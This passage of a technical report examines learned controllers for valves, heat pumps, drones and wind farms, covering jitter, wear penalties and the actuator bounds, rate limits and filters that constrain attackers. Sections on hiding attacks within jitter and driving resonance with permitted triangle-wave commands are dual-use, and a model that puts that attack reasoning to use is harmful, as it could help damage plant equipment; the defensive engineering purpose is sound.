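‖d*a*/d*t*‖ ≤ ‖*J* d*s*/d*t*‖ + ‖*J*‖ ‖d*ε*/d*t*‖

Here *s* is the true state, *ε* is the error in the reading, and *J* is the policy's steepness, or how much the command changes for a small change in the reading. The first term is the response to real changes, and the second is the most that noise can add. If a policy opens a valve by 50 percentage points per degree, a 0.1 °C flicker in the reading moves the valve by 5 points even though the real temperature stays the same. On a simulated hopping robot, noise of up to a tenth of each reading's usual spread raised the jitter score by 28 percent with one algorithm and 46 percent with another.

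Simulators also tend to simplify actuators. A policy trained only on valves that move instantly may push too hard when a real valve responds late, and then overshoot. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, found that real heating valves took one to two minutes to move, whereas their simulator moved them instantly. The delay made little difference because their controller acted only every 30 minutes, but it would matter much more to a controller that acts every few seconds.

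Ahn and colleagues tested how well learned policies transfer from a simulated robot arm to a real one. On the first task, the policy without smoothing reached the target area and stayed there in every simulated trial, but in only 3 of 36 trials on the real arm, which oscillated more than the simulated one. On the second task, placing a cube, the real arm jittered less than the simulated one. Delays missing from the simulation may explain part of the difference on the first task, but the real arm's images and sensor readings also differed from the simulated ones.

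### Jitter on a real drone

The drone tests by Mysore and colleagues give the clearest measurements of what jitter costs on real hardware. An earlier learned flight controller, Neuroflight, had a reward that its designers had carefully tuned for smoothness in simulation. In real flight its motor commands still oscillated rapidly. Mysore and colleagues used a simpler reward and added two penalties to the training process, one for changing the command from one moment to the next and one for responding differently to nearly identical readings. They compared both with a conventional hand-tuned controller:

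| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amperes) | Jitter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight, best version | 5.2 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| With both penalties, average of ten | 9.3 | 4.9 | 0.16 |

The smoothed controllers drew almost 80 percent less current than Neuroflight, but their tracking error was almost 80 percent larger. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. Some of the reduction in current may come from the simpler reward. Mysore and colleagues also report that the motors heated up and wore less, but the measurements they give are of current. Lower current means cooler windings, so the claim of less wear is plausible for the motor's insulation but weaker for the bearings.

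More recent work suggests jitter is common but not inevitable. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, the controller trained without smoothing had more high-frequency movement in its commands than a standard controller on 4,309 of 4,319 test clips. But *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned policy for a chemical reactor's valve that was smoother than the method it was compared with, although its designers added no smoothness term. Their reward did penalise the square of the valve opening, and in the analysis by Seyde and colleagues, this kind of penalty favours intermediate commands.

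### Penalties on changing commands

A designer can put the penalty in the training process, as on the drone, or in the reward. In Ali and colleagues' hotel controller, each change in a valve's position reduces the reward in proportion to the size of the change.

Penalising changes of setting reduces some controllers' performance more than others'. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, simulated a seven-zone office in which a controller selected one of four fan settings every five minutes. The penalty reduced their own controller's fluctuations by 69 percent, with almost no effect on energy use or comfort. It also steadied the nine other controllers tested, but raised their energy use by about 3 to 9 percent. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' controller predicts how the building will warm or cool if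 the settings stay the same, so it can skip changes that would achieve little. Yang and colleagues suggest that fewer changes may extend equipment life, but the simulation did not measure wear.

Ahn and colleagues compared six smoothing methods on simulated robots. Their own method starts with a weak penalty and strengthens it during training, so the policy learns to do the task first and then to do it smoothly. It cut jitter by 63 percent on average without reducing performance on the three most complex robots. It added about 20 percent to training time, compared with 84 percent for the slowest of the other methods. Too strong a penalty can make a controller sluggish. In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the smoothest policy could no longer follow the required path well.

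No penalty of this kind guarantees smooth commands, because jitter can still add more reward than the penalty subtracts. Noise in the readings can also undo much of the benefit. With one algorithm, the hopping robot's jitter score under Ahn and colleagues' method rose from 0.26 with clean readings to 1.43 at the highest noise level, close to the unsmoothed policy's 1.51 with clean readings.

Penalties in the reward can prevent a controller from learning when rewards are rare. In tests by Seyde and colleagues, adding a penalty for large commands to such tasks led the ordinary policies to make small commands instead of exploring to find the reward, and they never learned the task.

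### Limits on steepness, and filters

Another remedy limits how sharply the policy may react. A policy π is *Lipschitz continuous* if, for any two readings *x* and *y*,

‖π(*x*) − π(*y*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *y*‖

If *L* is 20 percentage points per degree, a temperature reading that flickers by 0.1 °C can move a valve by at most 2 points. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) builds the limit into the network by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. Designers often penalize steepness during training instead, as *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes, but this encourages the network to stay within the limit without enforcing it.

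A limit built into the network mathematically guarantees a cap on the response to a given change in the reading, but it doesn't limit how often the network responds. If the temperature really swings by 1 °C, the valve may swing by 20 points every time, and the valve's own movements may keep the temperature swinging.

The guarantee can also fail when the machine can't follow the policy's output exactly. In the house that Manjavacas and colleagues studied, the policy calculated continuous valve openings, but the valves could only be fully open or fully shut. A tiny change in a smooth output can then flip a valve if the output is near the switching point.

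Such a limit can prevent a sharp reaction when the situation calls for one. One of the methods Ahn and colleagues compared, LipsNet++, penalises steepness during training. With one learning algorithm, it reduced performance by 29 and 33 percent on two simulated robots but raised it by 63 percent on a third.

Designers could instead leave the policy unchanged and filter its output, for example by averaging the last few commands. This reliably reduces fast changes in the signal, but it also delays the command, and a policy trained without the filter may overreact to the delay. When Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on their simple tracking task, two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the policy lose control completely. Training with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks but not on the drone.

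### Charging for wear

A more direct remedy is to put the cost of wear in the reward. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, did this for a simulated heat pump. They divided the price of a compressor, about €2,000, by its rated life of about 150,000 starts, and charged the controller 1.33 cents per start. Starts in quick succession cost extra. They then trained two common algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on the same reward and tested them over two fortnights:

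| Heating period | Controller | Starts a day | Change in running cost | Change in discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Built-in | 1.07 | | |
| Peak | SAC | 0 | +11% | −91% |
| Peak | PPO | 4.29 | −31% | −18% |
| Typical | Built-in | 1.50 | | |
| Typical | SAC | 0 | +53% | −33% |
| Typical | PPO | 2.64 | −38% | −4% |

The controller trained with SAC kept the compressor running continuously and varied its power. The one trained with PPO switched the compressor on and off more often than the built-in controller did, even though it was penalized for every start. A wear penalty alone therefore doesn't guarantee less wear, and designers still have to check what the trained policy does.

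SAC's result may also be better than a real machine could achieve. The simulation counted the compressor as running whenever it was above 0.1 percent of capacity, but Ahmed and colleagues put the minimum for a real variable-speed unit at 10 to 20 percent. SAC's average command in the typical period was 9.8 percent, so a real compressor would probably have had to stop at times. SAC also changed the compressor's power more from step to step than the built-in controller did, and the reward did not penalize this.

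Ahmed and colleagues calculate that in the peak period the avoided starts were worth about twice the extra running cost, but they probably mix units. They give the heat pump's energy use as about 3.5 kilowatt-hours in two weeks, far too little to heat a house, and BOPTEST, the simulation platform they used, normally reports energy and cost per square metre of floor. If these figures are also per square metre, the extra electricity for the whole house would cost many times more than the avoided wear.

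Battery wear is harder to account for in a reward, because batteries age at rest as well as in use. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) warns that a simple penalty per cycle can be very inaccurate, while a more accurate ageing model may estimate the damage only over a longer period. The controller then receives the estimate too late to connect the damage with a particular action. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simplified reward that discouraged deep cycles and reduced the calculated damage in numerical experiments, but the reward left out ageing at rest, temperature and the speed of charging. The reward in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) covers ageing both at rest and in use.

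A wind farm controller can turn some turbines slightly away from the wind so that their wakes miss the turbines behind them. This can raise total output, but it also changes the loads on the turbines. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) uses a reward based only on power. A wind-tunnel study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026), also optimizes for power, though it notes that structural loads and component life matter in practice. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of simulated test problems, adds a penalty for loads, but one of its two simulators cannot estimate loads and uses a substitute.

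Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained controllers for simulated wind turbines to produce more power while keeping the increase in fatigue load below 10, 20 or 30 percent. With the fatigue exponent of 3 used earlier, a 10 percent larger load swing shortens a part's life by about a quarter, and a 30 percent larger swing shortens it by more than half.

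### Wear in real use

Published accounts of learned controllers in working buildings contain little about wear. Manjavacas and colleagues used a learned controller to run the heating in a house near Madrid, one of the few occupied buildings where this has been done. In simulation, they had tried up to twelve actions an hour and found no substantial improvement over slower control. They chose two an hour to avoid starting the compressor too often.

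During the trial, in late March and early April, the controller kept the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump close to 34 °C. Manjavacas and colleagues reasonably argue that this steadiness could extend the equipment's life, but the compressor may still have stopped often, because a heat pump can cycle on and off while holding one temperature. They leave a penalty for compressor starts to future work.

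Ali and colleagues' hotel controller is still in shadow mode, so it cannot yet provide evidence about wear. Larger plants may have better records, since their maintenance departments often already log starts and repairs.

Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. An operator could count compressor starts, valve reversals and total valve travel for a season before and a season after installing a learned controller. Weather and occupants would differ between the seasons, and Manjavacas and colleagues note that such differences make comparisons difficult in an occupied house, but a large increase in starts would still be clear. Showing that the controller made machines fail sooner would take years and many machines.

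### Jitter as cover for an attack

A controller that normally jitters makes malicious jitter harder to recognise. Suppose a valve normally reverses direction about 100 times a day, give or take 10. An attacker who adds 200 reversals triples the count. If a jittery controller already causes about 2,000 reversals a day, give or take 200, the same attack stays within the normal daily variation. When the valve fails early, the staff will probably blame the controller. The engineers at Natanz were similarly used to centrifuges breaking.

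Nobody appears to have tested this argument in an experiment, and it has limits. In the example, the jittery controller does ten times as much damage as the attacker, so the owner would gain more from fixing the controller than from catching the intruder. An attack that relies on resonance may also be harder to hide. Mysore and colleagues found that jitter from neural networks often spreads over many frequencies without a distinct peak. An attacker's steady rhythm would add one, which a long enough recording could reveal.

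Smoothness training makes normal behaviour more regular, which should help a monitor detect anomalies. But it offers no protection once an attacker can replace the controller's commands, because the penalties and the limit on steepness affect only what the policy calculates, while the actuator responds to whatever command arrives. A limit that stops the attacker's commands has to sit outside the policy, between the attacker and the actuator.

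Training can help a little if the attacker can falsify only the sensor readings, because the false values still pass through the policy. If the policy has a built-in limit of 20 points of valve movement per degree, a false change of 0.1 °C moves the valve by at most 2 points, but an attacker who can shift the reading by 3 °C can still move it by up to 60 points.

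## What do fixed bounds and rate limits prevent, and what do they miss?

A fixed bound or rate limit between the controller and the actuator applies to every command, whether it comes from an operator, an intruder or a neural network. For some systems, engineers can choose these limits and prove in advance that no sequence of permitted commands leads to a dangerous state. Such proofs work for dangers that depend on the present state of the plant, such as an overflowing tank, but not for wear, which depends on everything the machine has done so far.

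### Every state that permitted commands can produce

The *reachable set* of a system contains every state that a sequence of permitted commands can produce. If none of these states is dangerous, the limits prevent the danger no matter which permitted commands an attacker sends.

In an invented tank, a valve can raise or lower the water level by up to 1 centimetre a minute, and the natural flow through the tank removes a tenth of any deviation from the normal level. If *x* is the deviation and *u* is the valve's effect, both in centimetres, then

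*x*ₖ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₖ + *u*ₖ

An attacker who keeps pushing the level up gains less each minute, because the outflow grows with the level. At 10 centimetres above normal, the outflow cancels the push. No other sequence of commands raises the level higher, so the reachable set runs from −10 to 10 centimetres. If the tank overflows at 8 centimetres, lowering the bound on *u* from 1 to 0.8 makes an overflow impossible.

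Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, solved the same problem for systems with several actuators and many interacting quantities. The exact reachable set is too hard to calculate for such systems, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. They give each state a score *V*, which is zero at the normal operating point and grows with the distance from it. They then look for a way of scoring that satisfies

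*V*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *aV*ₖ + (1 − *a*)*m*

for every permitted command, where *m* is the number of actuators and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. A score that starts at zero can then never exceed *m*, and the states that score *m* or less form the ellipsoid. It may include some states that the system can't actually reach, so the method errs on the side of safety.

To design safer limits, they describe each danger as a region beyond a boundary, such as a maximum pressure, and search for the loosest bounds that keep the ellipsoid out of that region. In an example with two actuators, the physical limits were 2.8 and 3.2. The limits had to fall to 2.7 and 2.3 to avoid one dangerous region, and to 1.3 and 0.9 to avoid a second one as well.

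The main test was a simulated platoon of three vehicles driving one metre apart at 60 kilometres an hour. Each vehicle had its own distance control and also received acceleration commands over a wireless network, which an attacker could falsify. When these commands were limited to about 1 metre per second squared, the attack made two vehicles collide. The calculated limits of about 0.2 metres per second squared prevented any collision.

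*DARIA*, a 2020 follow-up by Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, simulated a platoon of four vehicles. An attacker controlled the commands to the first and last vehicles and tried to make the middle two crash. With acceleration and braking limited to 4 metres per second squared, steadily braking the first vehicle and accelerating the last caused the crash in two seconds. With a limit of 2.3, this attack failed, but a computer search found an alternating pattern that caused the crash in eight seconds. An engineer who tested only the steady attack might have wrongly called the platoon safe. With a limit of 1.58, a calculation ruled out every collision.

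This protection is strong because it doesn't require anyone to detect the attack. A fixed bound on an actuator also works without sensor readings. Giraldo and colleagues point out that a safety controller that steers a system away from danger needs true readings, which an attacker may be able to falsify. The proof covers every command a learned controller could send, so nobody has to understand why it chose a particular one.

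### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to a linear model, in which doubling the commands doubles the response. Most real equipment behaves this way only near its usual operating point, and an attacker will try to move it away from there. If the model underestimates the response, the calculated limits may be too loose. Giraldo and colleagues suggest using several linear models, one for each operating point, but leave this to future work.

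The system also has to be stable, meaning that deviations shrink on their own. If nothing flowed out of the invented tank, the factor of 0.9 would be 1, and even a tiny permitted inflow would eventually make the tank overflow. In an unstable system the factor is above 1, so deviations grow on their own. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set then has no limit.

The platoon is stable only because each vehicle's own controller keeps correcting the distance. The guarantee therefore holds against false wireless commands, but not if the intruder also takes over that controller. Many industrial processes also rely on a controller to keep them stable, so engineers need to state which parts of the plant they assume an attacker can't reach.

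Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, studied what happens when attacker and defender share the actuators. The attacker controls a fraction of the permitted input and the defender controls the rest, so the total always stays within its limits. Trodden and colleagues calculated how large the attacker's share must be before no defence can guarantee that the system stays in its safe region. If *ρ* is the factor by which a deviation changes at each step without control, a share above the following value is enough:

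- (1 + *H*(1 − *ρ*))/2 for a stable system, where *H* is the size of the safe region divided by the largest push in one step
- 1/(1 + *ρ*) when *ρ* is 1 or more

For the invented tank, with a safe region of 8 centimetres either way and the original bound of 1, the first formula gives 0.9, so an attacker would need more than 90 percent of the valve's range to force an overflow against a good defence. In a system whose deviations grow by 10 percent at each step, 48 percent of the input range is enough. An attacker with half the input range can cancel the defender's corrections, and the deviations then grow on their own.

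These thresholds can overstate the share an attacker needs, since less was sometimes enough in the numerical examples. The formulas also assume that the system's slowest-fading or fastest-growing motion doesn't oscillate, so they don't apply directly to resonance.

Permitted ranges that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. In *Quantifying Cyber-Vulnerability in Power Electronics Systems via an Impedance-Based Attack Reachable Domain*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (May 2026), whose group also found a dangerous setpoint in a five-inverter microgrid, calculated how close permitted changes can bring a simulated network to instability. The changes were to power and voltage setpoints and the inverters' internal control settings, all within the ranges that the communication protocol accepts. Their index is the share of the stability margin that the worst such change uses up, and values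 above 1 mean that the attacker can make the network unstable.

For one oscillation in a small network, the index was 0.43 for setpoints alone, 0.81 for control settings alone, and 1.62 for both together. The combination would have passed a range check on each value. In a larger simulated network, four of nine inverter sites scored above 1, although all nine met the usual requirements for grid strength. The study included no hardware test, and its results depend heavily on the network.

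### A resonant system behind both limits

The carriage with a natural frequency of 0.5 Hz and a multiple of 25 shows what a bound and a rate limit do against resonance. If a steady command of 1 unit moves the carriage by 1 unit, a static bound of ±10 units keeps any steady command from moving it more than 10 units. The rate limit of 5 units per second allows a full move from −10 to 10 in four seconds.

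At its fastest, a 0.5 Hz sine wave changes by π times its height per second, so the rate limit allows a height of up to 5/π, or about 1.6 units. The resonance multiplies this by 25, so the carriage swings about 40 units to either side. That is four times as far as a steady command at the bound would move it, although the command uses about a sixth of its permitted range.

A triangle wave works slightly better for the attacker because it always moves at the full permitted rate. It rises for one second and falls for one second, reaching a height of 2.5 units. The carriage responds almost entirely to the triangle's 0.5 Hz sine component, whose height is 8/π², or 81 percent, of the triangle's. The carriage therefore swings about 51 units.

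| Limits on the command | Worst repeating pattern at 0.5 Hz | Swing to either side |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 units, no rate limit | Square wave, ±10 | 318 |
| ±10 units, 5 units per second | Triangle wave, ±2.5 | 51 |
| ±10 units, 1 unit per second | Triangle wave, ±0.5 | 10 |

In *An Optimal Control Approach to Compute the Performance of Linear Systems*, Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai worked out which input produces the largest output from a stable linear system when the input's size and rate of change are both limited. The worst input consists of ramps at the full rate, like those in the triangle wave, and, where there is time to reach the bound, periods at the bound. For the carriage, the worst case is the same triangle wave moved up so that its peaks touch 10. Its average of 7.5 adds to the swing, and the carriage reaches about 58.

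The rate limit has still removed more than four fifths of the swing that the static bound alone would allow. How much it helps depends on the natural frequency *f*₀. As long as the triangle fits inside the static bound, the largest swing around the average is

*R*/(π²*ζf*₀)

where *R* is the rate limit and *ζ* the damping ratio. A system with the same damping and a natural frequency of 5 Hz would swing by only about 5 units under the 5-unit limit, but one at 0.25 Hz, close to the natural swing of a large power grid, would swing by about 101. Rate limits are therefore good protection against fast resonances and poor protection against slow ones.

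### Wear only adds up

Wear is harder to limit because it never goes down by itself. If *D* is the share of a part's life that it has used up, as in Miner's rule, and *d* is the damage from one step of operation, then

*D*ₖ₊₁ = *D*ₖ + *d*ₖ

Wear builds up like water in a tank with no outflow. Because *d* is never negative, any permitted pattern that causes some wear will bring *D* to 1 if it continues long enough. Fixed limits can reduce *d*, but they only set a minimum time before failure and can't prevent it. If permitted commands can use up at most a share *w* of the part's life each day, the part should last at least 1/*w* days.

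Suppose a valve drive can make 100,000 full strokes before it wears out. With a rate limit of 5 percentage points per second, a full stroke takes 20 seconds, so an attacker can force at most 4,320 strokes a day, and the drive should last at least 23 days. A limit of 1 point per second raises that minimum to 116 days. In normal service, at 50 strokes a day, the drive would last five and a half years.

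The owner can use the 23-day minimum to decide how often to check the drive. If a technician reads an independent stroke counter every week, an attacker can use up at most 30 percent of a new drive's life between readings. A yearly reading would come far too late. Safes work on a similar principle. Manufacturers rate some of them by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools, and the owner needs a guard who comes round more often than that.

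The calculation has to include resonance. Suppose a part on the carriage survives ten million cycles when the carriage swings by 10 units, and its fatigue exponent is 3. At one cycle every two seconds, the part would last about 231 days. If resonance increased the swing to 51 units, it would last less than two days. An engineer who calculated the minimum from the size of the commands alone would greatly underestimate the damage.

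The minimum time is also no more accurate than the estimate of wear, which is rough for fatigue, and a part already half worn has only half that time left. Engineers should therefore plan inspections around a shorter time than the formula gives.

Some steels have an endurance limit, a stress level below which fatigue should not break a part as long as it doesn't corrode. Fixed limits can prevent fatigue failure in these steels, rather than only delay it, if they keep every stress swing below that level, including swings that resonance enlarges. But valve seals, motor bearings and transformer insulation generally have no comparable level at which they can work forever.

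### Where a limit sits and what it covers

Most limits apply to one device at a time. If each of 1,000 inverters may change its output by 10 kilowatts a second, together they can change the total by 10 megawatts a second. Dividing the allowance among them would prevent this but leave each inverter almost unable to respond to local conditions. A limit on the total works better, provided all commands pass through one place where equipment can add them up. The reachable-set method can also handle several devices at once, as it does for the vehicles in a platoon, but only if the engineer includes all of them in the model. Each of the three valves whose pressure waves met in one pipe would have passed a separate calculation.

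Commands that stay within their limits can also produce a large response. In the carriage example, the command never exceeded 2.5 units, but the movement reached 51. A trip limit of 15 units on the movement would stop the triangle wave after about six seconds. However, it needs a sensor that the attacker can't falsify, so it loses the main advantage of a fixed bound on the actuator, which needs no such sensor. It also wouldn't stop a smaller swing that stays below 15 units and slowly wears out a part.

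The limit also has to keep working after attackers break in, unlike the safety instructions they overrode at the American site in the FBI's advisory. Giraldo and colleagues prefer to build the limit into the equipment. In their example, a valve that can pass 470 litres a second could make a tank overflow. If 330 litres a second is too little to cause an overflow, installing a valve that can't pass more than that solves the problem, and nobody can undo it with a password or a software update.

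Hardware is less flexible, though, because a plant that later needs more water has to buy another valve. Giraldo and colleagues therefore also consider limits that tighten only after signs of an attack or when the system gets close to danger. They warn that software that sets these limits may become another target. They suggest keeping a second set of actuators with a narrower range and switching to it with an analog signal. That would protect the range, but the plant would again depend on detecting the attack in time.

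### Why not just tighten the limits?

Tighter limits can stop the attack on the carriage, but they can also prevent moves the process needs. A rate limit of about 1 unit per second keeps the swing at 10, no more than a steady command could produce, but a full move from −10 to 10 then takes 20 seconds instead of 4. If the process sometimes needs that move within 10 seconds, for example after a sudden loss of load, the tighter limit creates a new danger. Tightening the static bound instead would be even worse, because without a rate limit the bound would have to shrink from ±10 to about ±0.3 to keep the swing at 10.

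The simulated platoon of three vehicles also took longer to reach the desired speed with the safe limits. Giraldo and colleagues found the slower response acceptable in their examples but acknowledge that it may not be acceptable in systems that need to react quickly.

One of those examples was a standard laboratory process with four connected water tanks and two pumps. Each pump could run at any voltage from 0 to 12, but the limits calculated to prevent an overflow kept the first pump between about 7.1 and 10.1 volts, around its normal setting of 8.6. That range may be fine for steady production, but turning the pump off would violate it. A real plant would need an exception for shutdowns, and the engineer would have to check that an attacker couldn't misuse it.

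Tighter limits are least practical against wear. A rate limit alone could guarantee the valve drive a ten-year life only if a full stroke took about 53 minutes, which would make the valve useless for most purposes. Yet 50 quick strokes a day cause little concern, because the harm comes from the total number of strokes. A rate limit controls that total only by slowing every stroke.

Tight limits are still a good choice for equipment that rarely needs to move far or fast. If a setpoint normally changes by 2 percent a day, an engineer loses little by forbidding a change of 50 percent in a minute. Operators can make unusual changes in person.

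### How a rate limit can cause an oscillation

A tight rate limit can also make a feedback loop unstable, because it delays the controller's corrections. When a command rises and falls too fast for the limit, the actuator keeps following it upwards even after it has started to fall. The actuator turns round only when it meets the command on the way down. If the command is a sine wave of height *A*, and the limit is tight enough to turn the output into a triangle wave of height *h*, the output lags by

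arccos(*h*/*A*)

where 360 degrees is one full cycle. With a rate limit of 5 units per second at 0.5 Hz, *h* is 2.5. A command of ±5 units therefore lags by 60 degrees, or a third of a second, and a command of ±10 units lags by about 76 degrees. A command of ±1.5 units passes without any delay, because it never reaches the rate limit.

Suppose a controller damps the carriage's swing by pushing against its motion, and the sensor, computer and actuator together delay the push by 40 degrees. The push removes energy from the swing as long as the delay is under 90 degrees, so the controller damps small swings. When a larger swing calls for ±5 units, the rate limit adds another 60 degrees of delay. With a total delay of 100 degrees, the push adds energy to the swing, though the carriage's friction may still keep the swing from growing.

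A pilot who corrects an aircraft's motion acts as the controller in a feedback loop, and if the aircraft responds too late, the corrections can drive a *pilot-induced oscillation*. In a 2022 thesis on the subject, Klyde writes that the extra lag from rate limiting can be enough to cause one. His example is a flight by the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, which oscillated severely although the usual linear measures had predicted good handling.

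The US National Academies' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* describes a test flight of an F-14 fighter with a backup control module that reduced the maximum speed of a control surface from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team thought this might cause trouble during in-flight refuelling, so the pilot approached the tanker in careful stages. The aircraft handled well to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. As soon as the probe made contact, it began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees.

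Measurements from a later flight with a similar oscillation showed that the pilot's control movements tripled in size in the seconds before contact, because he had started to aim at the basket instead of keeping formation with the tanker. These larger movements reached the rate limit. The gradual approach had given no warning because the earlier, smaller movements had stayed below the limit.

A protective limit in software can have the same effect. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the aircraft maker Saab, explain that designers place software rate limiters ahead of hydraulic actuators to keep the actuators from reaching their own limits. They write that a modern unstable fighter such as Saab's Gripen typically has a *phase margin* (the extra lag its control loop can take before the loop becomes unstable) of 45 degrees. A saturated limiter adds lag that can use up much of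 this margin. Saab lost two Gripens to pilot-induced oscillations. According to FlightGlobal, the company then added filters to the flight software that removed the delay when the pilot moved the stick rapidly.

Limits on the size and rate of commands can also destabilize controllers that adjust themselves during operation. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) tested earlier adaptive designs whose stability proofs had left out these limits, and the designs became unstable once the limits applied. The paper's own design accounts for both limits from the start, as well as the lag added by the filter that enforces the rate limit.

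An industrial plant usually reacts more slowly than a fighter jet, so a lag of a third of a second may not matter. But a rate limit of ten percentage points per five minutes, like the one on the hotel valves, can delay a large correction by much longer. Engineers who add such a limit to a learned controller should therefore train it with the limit in place and test it with disturbances large enough to reach the limit.

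## Which limits take account of timing, frequency and accumulated wear?

Limits that depend on a machine's past use, such as how many times a motor has started that day, require some record of that use. Relays that count starts have protected motors for decades, and ship engines have forbidden speed ranges to protect the shaft from resonance. Limits on total fatigue damage are much rarer, although the calculations behind them are well established.

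### Limits on starting

Limits on starting give a motor time to cool. Efficient Plant (2015), a maintenance magazine, explains that the weakest part may be the winding or the metal bars and rings of the rotor. A temperature sensor in the winding may not protect the rotor, so the standards bodies NEMA, in the United States, and the IEC, internationally, limit how often a motor may start. For large motors, or if the load's inertia is unknown, the usual rule is two starts from cold or one from hot (Maintenance Technology, 2015).

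The simplest of these limits set a minimum time between starts or a maximum number of starts per hour. It often makes sense to use both, because a limit of three starts an hour would allow all three within a minute, while a ten-minute wait alone would allow six an hour.

A more refined relay estimates the heat itself. As the relay maker SEL describes it, the relay calculates heating from the current, allows for cooling, and trips when the estimate reaches a threshold. In an example from the manual of the *469 Motor Management Relay*, two cold starts or one hot start use up nearly all of a motor's thermal capacity. The share in use then falls as

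*H* = *H*₀ e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *H*₀ is the share just after the start, *t* is the time since then and *τ* is 300 minutes. A new start needs 62.5 percent of the capacity to be free, including a safety margin. After 300 minutes 37 percent is still in use and 63 percent is free, so the relay blocks a stopped motor for five hours.

These functions help only when they are enabled. The limit in GE's *Maximum Starting Rate* is off by default and preset to three starts an hour. The hourly limit and minimum wait in the *339 Motor Protection System* are also off by default. By contrast, the limit in Schneider Electric's *Maximum Number of Starts* is on by default and allows six starts in 30 minutes before blocking further starts for five minutes.

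Start limits also protect mainly against heat, which dissipates, rather than against accumulated wear. Like the timers that prevent short cycling, they still allow enough starts in a year to wear out switch contacts and couplings early.

### Speeds that a machine must cross quickly

Some machines have a resonance in the middle of their working speed range, so a maximum speed cannot keep them away from it. The limits have to allow the operator to run the machine through the dangerous speeds but not hold it there.

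Under IACS's *UR M68* (2015), a requirement of the international association of ship classification societies, a ship's engine must pass rapidly through any speeds at which the twisting stress in the shaft exceeds the limit for continuous running. These *barred speed ranges* may not lie above 80 percent of the rated speed in normal operation. According to DNV's *Increased risk of shaft fatigue*, every ship with a two-stroke engine coupled directly to its propeller has resonances in its working range.

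The rule works only if the shaft speed reading is accurate and the engine has enough spare power to accelerate through the barred speed range in bad weather or with a fouled hull. ABS's *Finding a workaround* reports that a growing number of operators find the crossing unacceptably slow in sea trials, and that most classification societies' rules require only that it be made "as quickly as possible". DNV's stricter rules set a calculated time limit, which its *How to calculate the allowable time for passing the barred speed range* explains.

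The time spent in the range matters because each second adds load cycles. A five-cylinder two-stroke engine turning at 55 rpm fires 275 times a minute, so the shaft goes through about 46 strong twists if the crossing takes ten seconds and 275 if it takes a minute. An ordinary rate limit on engine speed can therefore increase the damage by slowing the crossing. A similar limit could have done the same to the centrifuges at Natanz.

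A rule that limits the time a turbine takes to cross its rough zone also needs to count and limit the crossings. Otherwise, an attacker could order quick, permitted crossings all day. Unit 2 at Sayano-Shushenskaya failed on its sixth crossing in one night.

### Filtering or capping a frequency

A *notch filter* can also be applied to the command itself, to weaken changes near a chosen frequency while letting slower and faster ones through. The invented carriage resonates at 0.5 Hz, and commands within its rate limit of 5 units per second could make it swing by about 51 units. A filter that cuts the 0.5 Hz part of the command to a tenth of its size would reduce the swing to about 5 units, without any sensor. The filter should come after the rate limit, because clipping a command can add back the frequency that the filter removed.

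The filter must be tuned closely to the carriage's natural frequency. If the carriage's mass rises by about a quarter, that frequency falls to 0.45 Hz. With the same damping ratio, a typical filter still tuned to 0.5 Hz would let through almost half of the dangerous content, and the carriage could swing by about 27 units. A wider filter would tolerate the change but delay ordinary commands more, which can destabilise a control loop. Filters are also useless for a breaker or a simple pump, which can only be on or off.

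A cap on oscillating energy can cover those devices too, because it only has to refuse the next switch. If *b* is the part of the command near the resonance, the limiter adds up

*E* = ∫ *b*² d*t*

over, say, the last 60 seconds. A sine wave of height *A* adds *A*²/2 each second. To keep a lasting swing below 10 units, the command's 0.5 Hz part must stay below 0.4, since the resonance multiplies it by 25. That gives a cap of 0.4² × 60/2, or 4.8.

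The worst permitted wave would reach this cap in a little over two seconds, when the carriage was swinging by about 7 units. The limiter would then hold the command steady. An attacker who spread the allowance as effectively as possible could make the carriage swing by only about 14 units. Each known resonance needs its own cap, and this one must leave some room for legitimate moves, because even a single move contains a little energy near 0.5 Hz.

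### Rules about order and duration

Some harmful patterns have no particular frequency. Engineers can describe them in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or for a stated time. For example,

G( stop → G₍₀,₆₀₀₎ ¬start )

means that whenever a pump stops, it must not start in the next 600 seconds. "G" stands for "always" and "¬" for "not". A similar rule could allow the ventilation fan to start only when its measured speed is close to zero. Another could end any freezer defrost after 30 minutes.

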